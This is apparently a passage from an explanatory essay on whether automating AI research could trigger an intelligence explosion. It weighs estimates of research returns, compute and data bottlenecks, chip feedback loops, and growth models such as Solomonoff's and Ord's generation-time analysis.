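Forethought gives more weight to image recognition than to the others because it is closest to today's leading AI systems. Even there, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough and comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

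Forethought's best guess from this evidence is that r is about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because compute grew during the years the data cover but would stay fixed in a software explosion. The higher range already includes upward adjustments for improvements made after the main training run and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Each adjustment could double r. Both are sensible, but they are matters of judgement, and either could move r from one side of 1 to the other.

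*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts r for software at around 1 or slightly higher, and gives roughly even odds that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. It also cites Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 60% chance that full automation would fit three years of progress into one.

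Chan and colleagues rely most on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

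These results are not fully independent. Davidson worked on several of them and also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Much of the underlying data comes from Epoch AI, which also published Ho and Whitfill's work. The estimates agree partly because they share a method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams with separate data would be.

One weakness of that method is how it measures research effort. Ho and Whitfill count the people who publish in a field, which leaves out work in other fields that the field draws on. Language models, for instance, use a way of connecting layers that became popular in computer vision. If neighbouring fields contributed a lot and their workforce grew more slowly than the field's own, the true effort grew more slowly than the count and r is higher than estimated, while r is lower if their workforce grew faster.

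What counts as an improvement is also unclear. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a finished model runs. Most estimates of r are based on training efficiency instead, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both. More efficient training also lets a company build a more capable model, but including this in the equation requires deciding how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a simple proportion, but they say this could be too low because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius.

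### From r to ten times the speed

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results in a four-step calculation of how quickly progress could accelerate. They average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before.
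2. For progress to become ten times as fast, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly training efficiency now doubles through better software.
4. Nine doublings, rounded up from 8.5, take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) months, or about 17.

After roughly a year and a half, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues say this would happen if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, but they do not present it as a forecast.

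The value of λ, 1.40, looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as though each new researcher made all the others more productive. Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as one of the frictions, which would normally put λ below 1. The high value may be partly because compute grew along with the workforce, so the estimate attributes to researchers some progress that came from the extra chips. When growth is steady, the ratio of λ to β is also much easier to estimate than either number separately.

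The 17-month figure depends as much on λ, which is uncertain, as on r. If r is still 1.39 but λ is 0.5, as in the three cases above, β is 0.36, each doubling takes 91% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration takes about 44 months instead of 17. Software would also have to become about 15 million times as efficient, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation. The returns would have to hold up through far more improvement, which is much less likely.

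However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when millions of AI researchers begin work. Including that jump would shorten the first doubling and every later one.

### When ideas get harder to find

In the best-known evidence for diminishing returns, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept doubling chip density about every two years only by putting far more people and money into the work. Mukunda uses this finding to argue that the power of intelligence is unlikely to keep increasing.

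Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. People catch the fish in shallow water first, and the rest are deeper and harder to fool. He cites drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Similarly, from 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Replacing the researchers with AI wouldn't solve the problem, because the difficulty comes from the state of the field, not from who does the research.

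All this shows that β is greater than zero, but not that r is below 1. The chip data suggest that r is above 1. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while effort increased 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of chip density, so r was about 5. Forethought reports similar figures from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips since 2006, and says they may be somewhat too high.

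Chip progress has nevertheless not accelerated explosively, because human engineers remained the scarce input and L did not grow automatically with A. Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 65% that AI systems that design chips could sustain accelerating progress through chip design alone. They raise the estimate to 75% for software and chip design combined, because the r values of loops that run together add up.

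Software could still turn out to resemble pharmaceuticals or theoretical physics more than chips. Mukunda recalls a 1975 lecture in which the physicist Paul Dirac said that second-rate physicists had found it easy to do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, but that first-rate physicists now found it very difficult to do even second-rate work. A field can change this much within one career, so a high r in the past doesn't guarantee a high r in the future.

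### How long the returns could last

Thorstad concedes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. His stronger argument is that ideas becoming harder to find might not prevent progress a little beyond present knowledge, but even a slow decline in research productivity becomes enormous when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. Someone who predicts an explosion has to show that fast growth will continue while AI improves by many orders of magnitude.

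Compounding alone doesn't favour either side, because the AI workforce compounds too, and the equation already accounts for both. Thorstad's point does weaken the assumption that λ and β stay constant. Their values summarise a historical period, and r must eventually fall below 1 because research can't improve software beyond its physical limits.

Both sides cite human population growth as a precedent. More people meant more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. Davidson and colleagues count about 200 million people in the year 0 and show that each doubling after that took less time than the one before, from 1,100 years for the first to 40 years for the fifth. Thorstad recalls that a famous 1960 model extrapolated this kind of growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

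The loop ran through five doublings before it broke. People in richer countries chose to have fewer children, which the model had not included, so more output no longer produced more people. AI progress could likewise accelerate for a long time without approaching infinity, and the acceleration may end for a reason that theorists' models omit. For example, an AI company might give most of its compute to paying customers instead of research. L would then grow more slowly than A, whatever the value of r.

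The calculation by Chan and colleagues requires the returns to last for 8.5 doublings. By the estimate Forethought uses for language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so researchers kept finding improvements through about 16 doublings. But compute grew enormously over the same period, and some good ideas only work, or only become visible, at a larger scale. With compute fixed, the easy ideas at that scale could run out sooner.

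There are two general reasons to expect r to be fairly stable. Forethought argues that a good idea usually improves software by a percentage, not a fixed amount, and that problems in a field vary in difficulty by many orders of magnitude. Together, these tend to make each doubling of effort produce about the same number of doublings of quality. The prices of solar panels and transistors have followed a similar rule for decades, falling by a regular percentage with each doubling of the total number produced. The parallel is loose, because those declines came partly from manufacturing experience. Forethought says a mistaken assumption in this part of its analysis could overturn its conclusion.

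Another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that computing power has grown exponentially, but performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for underground oil has improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows this slowly, he argues, the underlying technology would have to improve much faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

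This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence itself will grow exponentially, but the growth equation doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only that doubling efficiency doubles research labour, which running twice as many copies can do. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds only a fixed amount of ability, like a fixed number of Elo points in chess. If β is 0.25, the fifth doubling takes two months instead of four, so the same gain in ability arrives twice as fast. Ability would still accelerate, though less than efficiency. How much acceleration is needed to reach superintelligence depends on how many doublings separate it from the first automated researchers, which r doesn't measure.

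### Why it has not happened already

If AI really has returns like these, we might expect to see some sign of an explosion by now. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, makes a version of this argument. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which rejected the idea. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, an interview clip, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real. But he says no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. He cites the history of science as an example of progress that isn't exponential.

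Science as a whole does resemble a self-improving system, since it produces computers, instruments and methods that help later scientists, but the feedback is weak. A better theory of gravity doesn't create more physicists, and a computer that saves a biologist an hour a day doesn't speed up the rest of her work. So although the record of science is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, it is poor evidence about what happens when each improvement directly enlarges the workforce. Chollet's point about bottlenecks is more serious, because the equation's only input is research labour. If experiments need something that stays scarce, adding labour will help less than λ suggests.

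Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) disputes the widespread belief in the AI industry that self-improvement will soon lead to a fast takeoff. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes Naam's view as being that an explosion is not imminent, a weaker claim than Chollet's.

The absence of an explosion so far is weak evidence about r. The condition for an explosion, that r exceeds 1, applies only once AI supplies the research labour. People still choose most of the research questions at AI companies, so L doesn't yet rise in step with A. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to start an explosion, though they think the newest systems are probably approaching that point. Until then, we would see a moderate speed-up whether r was high or low.

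In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would add dramatically to what AI can do. This challenges the weakest part of the estimates, which take λ from human researchers. A thousand copies of one model may all try the same idea first, whereas a thousand people bring different educations and habits of thought to a problem. If β is 1.01, as in the average that Chan and colleagues use, a fall in λ from 1.40 to 0.9 is enough to bring r below 1.

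AI researchers also have advantages that could raise λ. They can share results instantly, read everything their colleagues have written, and be assigned different approaches to explore. No one knows which effect is larger, and historical data can't settle the question because no field has increased its workforce a thousandfold in a year. Economists have tested equations like this one mainly on economies that grow by a few per cent a year.

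Better evidence would have to come from inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. A company could run a similar test of λ today by putting 100 AI agents on one research problem and 1,000 on another of the same difficulty. If the larger group made progress only slightly faster on many such pairs of problems, Naam would probably be right about the swarms, and premise 2 would need a much lower β to hold.

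## Limits set by computing power, data and missing abilities

The growth equation has one input, research labour. AI research also needs chips for experiments and data for training, and it includes tasks that AI may not master for years. Premise 3 holds if none of these shortages stops the loop early. The shortage of compute is probably the most serious, because in a software intelligence explosion the AI workforce grows enormously while the stock of chips stays the same.

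### A million researchers and the same chips

Finding enough compute to run AI researchers should be easy. Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be millions of them. They divide the roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or short pieces of text, that OpenAI can generate per day by the about 500,000 tokens needed for one researcher's working day. This gives roughly 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

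AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million equally good AI ones and keeps the same chips for experiments. Each researcher's share falls to a thousandth of what it was, so an experiment that used to take a day on one person's share would take nearly three years. The AI researchers can pool their chips, think harder about which experiments to run, catch bugs before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early. Their progress would depend largely on how far extra thought can replace extra experiments.

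Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). One common formula is

Y = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, all set to 1 at the start. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on the pace. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), so extra labour always helps, but by less and less.

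| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 330 | no ceiling |

These are the speeds before ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from the wider economy imply a maximum speedup of between about 2 and about 100 times. Epoch AI used a figure of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies that even unlimited researchers would make AI progress only six times as fast.

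Forethought thinks it implausible that the ceiling is below a tenfold speed-up. AI researchers can test ideas on smaller models first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory, and the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, not a thousandfold. Forethought's best guess is that σ for AI research lies between 0.83 and 1. A million researchers would then speed up progress 10 to 32 times, and the ceiling would matter mainly later. At 0.83, for example, another thousandfold increase in researchers would raise the speed-up only from 10 times to 24 times.

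The criticism of the factory figures is sound, but Forethought bases its own range on judgement and conversations with AI researchers. It estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### What the companies' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ inside AI companies. It uses 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in this period. If compute can easily replace staff, the companies should have shifted strongly towards it.

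In the first of two specifications, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, so research compute per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

The second specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. This gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would achieve nothing.

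The two results disagree because calculations got cheaper while experiments close to the size of a training run got more expensive. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment went up despite cheaper calculations, and it rose faster than wages. The share of spending that went to staff fell. That fall is a sign of substitution if the companies were buying cheap calculations in place of labour, but of the opposite if they were buying ever more expensive experiments because their researchers couldn't do without them.

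The data are too weak to show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would, especially in the second specification. The estimate from the first specification is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They call the results qualitatively similar, although the two values are on opposite sides of the threshold.

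If σ is above 1, an automated loop speeds up when the returns to research effort, *r*, exceed 1, as before. No value of *r* calculated from ordinary diminishing returns is enough to cause an explosion if σ is below 1. Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case a fixed team of human researchers could start an explosion without AI.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues rely on, also worked out the borderline case. Compute takes about two-thirds of the companies' research spending, so they give labour a weight of one-third. Doubling the researchers without adding chips then raises research input by 26%. This divides every estimate of *r* by three and brings all the central values below 1. The average falls from 1.39 to 0.46, and the top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07. If the correction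 is right, AI progress would speed up after full automation and then slow down, rather than becoming ten times as fast within 17 months.

### How large an experiment has to be

The correction assumes that better software doesn't let a company run more experiments, which may be wrong. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, each using 1% as much compute as its largest training run. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run 1,000 experiments a month on models as capable as the ones it tested before. But if an experiment is useful only when it uses 1% of the compute of the largest run, the company can still run only 100 useful ones a month, because it has the same chips and its largest run uses as much compute as before.

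In the first case, experiments multiply along with the AI workforce, and compute barely limits the feedback loop. In the second, the number of useful experiments is fixed. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson also considers it crucial whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones.

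Some of the most valuable improvements are hard to see at small scale. The transformer design, for example, gives large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Of that gain, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving a factor of 2.6 for everything else.

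Some evidence also suggests that small experiments can be enough. Researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how well much larger ones will perform. Forethought adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Such experiments were therefore probably not the only constraint on progress, though they could become the main one once researchers are no longer scarce.

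Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past improvements may also have favoured large scale because companies kept adding chips and had little incentive to look for methods that didn't need more of them. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might look for such methods and find more of them. This is possible, but nobody has tried it with a workforce of that size.

If researchers learned to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth as large, they could run a thousand times as many, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-off gain like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from ever smaller experiments. AI companies could learn a lot about whether this is realistic by checking their own records to see how often the method that did better in a small test also did better at full size.

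### Fields that can make their own data

Data could also limit the loop by determining which abilities improve. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People can write demonstrations for AI to learn from, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that is already better than they are.

In coding and mathematics, a computer can check the results, so reinforcement learning needs no human examples and still works when the AI is better than any human programmer. Computers can also check the results of much of AI research.

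Biology benefits less because feedback from cells and patients is slower and noisier. Many questions in law, management or politics have no agreed answer to check against. Genewein and colleagues think that training on data from an AI's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage of data relatively smoothly. That is more plausible where simulations are accurate, as in chess, than in biology, where a simulated patient leaves out whatever biologists don't yet know.

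Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow kind. AI could keep getting better at AI research while its medical or managerial skills improved slowly. That would be an intelligence explosion of a sort, but it would not produce superintelligence. The broad capabilities might catch up later if the narrow systems discovered ways to learn from far less data.

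Data also complicates the estimates of *r*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, for example through better filtering of text. Filtering seems to bring a one-time gain, since a company can remove the worst text only once. It may be easier to keep producing data for later stages of training, particularly if AI systems learn to design training exercises themselves.

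### The task that AI can't do

Even with enough chips and data, one missing ability can hold back AI progress. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. When AI has made that step ten times as efficient, training uses 55% as much compute as before. Even if the step needed no compute, training would still use 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which AI progress speeds up while the easy step improves, then stalls until AI can improve the other one.

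A METR experiment shows how a spurt of progress can end. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less, but after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run, further spending achieved almost nothing. This was only one optimisation task, and newer agents may get further, but the result suggests that a company may not be able to buy as much research as it likes by running agents for longer.

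People can ease the bottleneck by moving to the tasks that AI can't do. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold when AI does nine-tenths of the work, but only if nothing can replace the last tenth, which is rarely the case. For example, a team that is poor at judging which idea is best can partly compensate by building and testing more ideas. With a typical economic estimate of how well tasks can replace one another, σ = 0.61, the limit rises from 10 times to about 370. The missing ability still limits the speed-up, and that limit rises only as AI learns more of the remaining tasks.

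### Efficiency and capability

The standard growth equation leaves out this difference between tasks. It measures labour by a single number, so enough weak researchers can always match one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is implausible because a hundred thousand students might never have thought of GPT, even though they could write far more code than Radford.

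His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no compute for its own tasks, but the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. If capability improves without efficiency, a fixed number of chips is spread over more and more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour.

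Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli compares its growth with the growth of research staff at the leading companies. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold per year and staff about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of the logarithms is 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's test to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After he removes the part of the trend due to more compute and allows for substitution between tasks, the ratio is 3.45.

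These numbers are uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs, but Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. It is also the input that researchers know least about, and the estimates he uses range from 9% growth a year to more than threefold growth a year.

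The capability figure is probably too high. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, but some decisions that take a person only minutes call for research taste. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so any bottleneck there would make an explosion less likely than the simulations suggest. On the other hand, it never allows for full automation, and it treats better-than-human judgement as only a gain in efficiency. In the model, many adequate attempts at a single task therefore still equal one brilliant attempt, so the objection about the students applies again on a smaller scale.

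### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli's objection also applies to what an explosion would produce. In the standard model, ten doublings of efficiency turn a million AI researchers into a billion equally good ones. Such a workforce might count as a superintelligence by some definitions, because it could outdo any human organisation. But none of its members would have ideas that people could not follow. By itself, the model predicts more labour rather than more intelligent workers, so it gives no reason to expect a difference in kind like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

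Whitfill and Wu say in a footnote that explosive growth in algorithms would bring explosive growth in intelligence if intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute increases. The growth equation can't show whether this assumption holds.

Still, more labour would probably lead to somewhat better researchers. A company with a billion AI researchers would surely set many of them to work on improved designs, and the gains from quality could be large. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times. The standard model may therefore underestimate how quickly the loop would speed up, but comparing good and excellent human researchers is a poor guide to the effect of AI researchers more capable than either.

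### The slower loops through chips

In practice, the stock of chips is growing fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing power 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplied together, these give growth of more than tenfold a year. Hardware and spending account for slightly over half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. A software explosion would at first have to do without the growth from hardware and spending, but AI could eventually speed that up too.

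Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI researchers, who design even better chips. In the chip production loop, AI helps build and operate chip factories, so the world makes more chips. Even if software improvements alone can't sustain an intelligence explosion, they might do so when combined with the chip technology loop, or with both loops.

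The feedback loops that are most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip design and about 80% for chip production. One likely reason chip production ranks highest is that a second factory doesn't require a new idea, so diminishing returns to research matter less. But chip factories take years to build, and the people or robots who build them need land, electricity and machines. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the loops other than software may take five to 20 years instead of a few months.

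Money links the loops, because a more capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. AI companies are already growing this way. Politics can interrupt this growth, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. A compute bottleneck would therefore delay an explosion, perhaps by a decade or more, but would not rule it out.

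### All the loops together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how these loops reinforce one another. It treats the economy as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to singular growth within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

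The simulation starts from full automation of software research, so it can't show when or whether that will happen. But the result suggests that a software loop too weak to cause an explosion by itself could still contribute to one over several years, because the other loops don't each have to be strong enough alone.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close the software loop is to sustaining itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and that software efficiency has recently grown at about the same rate as research effort, counting both staff and compute. The loop can therefore sustain itself if 4.5 extra points double research output, or raise it by about 15% per point.

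To estimate the actual figure, they assume that AI did not affect productivity in February 2025 and then use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff later reported. They think this gain is very likely too high. Models gained 16 points over the same period, so each point added about 9% to productivity. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research output by a little under half, which is not enough to produce the next doubling.

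However, an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise in the effect per point. If almost all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%, and the loop has already passed the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold and came with the same eight points, each added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to increase as AI becomes useful for more of the work.

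The calculation also holds chips and data fixed. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, the contributions of the software loop and the economic loops must add up to more than 1. At 9% per point, the software loop contributes a little under 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute a little over 0.4. They list estimating this condition as future work.

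## How the length of each improvement cycle shapes the speed

A self-sustaining feedback loop can still be slow if each cycle takes years. AI progress could accelerate towards infinity or only become very fast, depending in part on whether and how quickly the cycles get shorter.

### Solomonoff's four years

Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers in two years, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the engineering. The AI systems now think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

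2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

after which computers would be infinitely fast. This is Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used slower figures. The cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Someone then spends a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists. Once they match the human ones in total ability, the research community is twice as large and costs halve every two years. His two equations are

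dc/dt = R × x

growth rate of x = k × c

- c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, starting at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1.
- R is yearly spending. If R is 0.1, a year's budget at the starting prices buys a tenth as much research ability as the human community has.
- k is a constant that makes costs halve every four years when c is 1.

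With R at 0.1, the research community becomes infinite after about 11 years. This takes less than five years with ten times the budget, and more than 21 with a tenth of it. The years are counted from the point when a machine with roughly human ability exists. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) points out that the model assumes computers add very little to the research community before then.

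Both versions assume that twice the research labour brings twice the rate of progress, that each doubling is no harder than the last, and that only thinking takes time. In the four-year version, the tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes, which would have to include designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of chips.

Solomonoff didn't expect infinity either, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. But he thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

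### Three kinds of growth

The word "explosion" can refer to three kinds of growth. In exponential growth, capability rises by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed interest rate. In the second kind, the percentage keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on every future date. In singular growth, capability passes every finite level before some fixed date.

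If A is capability and k is a constant, an example of each is

- exponential: dA/dt = k × A
- faster than exponential: dA/dt = k × A × (1 + ln A)
- singular: dA/dt = k × A<sup>2</sup>

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table starts all three at 1 and at the same speed, with k equal to ¼ per year.

| Years | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
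| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 40 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 8 | 7.4 | 595 | – |
| 12 | 20 | 194 million | – |

The singular column is a continuous version of the four-year model, in which capability reaches 2 after two years and 4 after three. After one year, the three kinds of growth are too similar to tell apart.

The second equation comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) also showed that raising A to any power above 1 produces a singularity, though it may be far away. If the power is 1.01 instead of 2, capability in the table becomes infinite after 400 years. The general test is to divide the climb into tiny steps and add up the time each one takes. Growth is singular if the endless climb takes a finite total time.

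The second kind covers only a narrow range of cases between the other two, but Ord describes a plausible way it could arise. If AI researchers learn a little from one another, each one's contribution might rise with the logarithm of their number. Total progress would then be proportional to A × ln A, which never becomes infinite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred this form for a similar reason, and because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

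An equation that predicts infinite growth by a fixed date can fit the data for a long time before it fails. The 1960 model of human population was fitted to two thousand years of data. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that the model predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. By Sandberg's account, though, population had stopped following the curve around 1970.

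### Improvement in steps

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl builds up in steps of that length. Those steps are too short for most people to notice, whereas a step in AI research can last months.

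Ord calls the duration of a step the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let T<sub>1</sub> be the generation time of the first cycle, T<sub>2</sub> that of the second, and so on, and let A<sub>n</sub> be capability after n cycles. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

1. T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … adds up to a finite time.
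2. A<sub>n</sub> grows without bound, so that it eventually passes every finite level.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles can finish by any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so capability on that date is finite. If capability has a bound, it stays finite however many cycles there are. But if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no bound, infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and capability passes every finite level before that time is up.

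Capability stays finite if improvement cycles never take less than some minimum time, even one second, because only a finite number of them can finish by any date. This is true even if the cycles get shorter and each one brings an enormous gain. Suppose every cycle lasts a year and adds the square of current capability, which is the step-by-step version of the singular equation. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million in the fifth year.

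Generation times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. If the cycles last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, about 80 of them finish in the first five years and about 12,000 in the first ten, but only finitely many finish by any given date. If each cycle instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years, which produces a singularity even if each cycle adds only 1 to capability. Solomonoff's model passes Ord's test because its generation times halve in this way.

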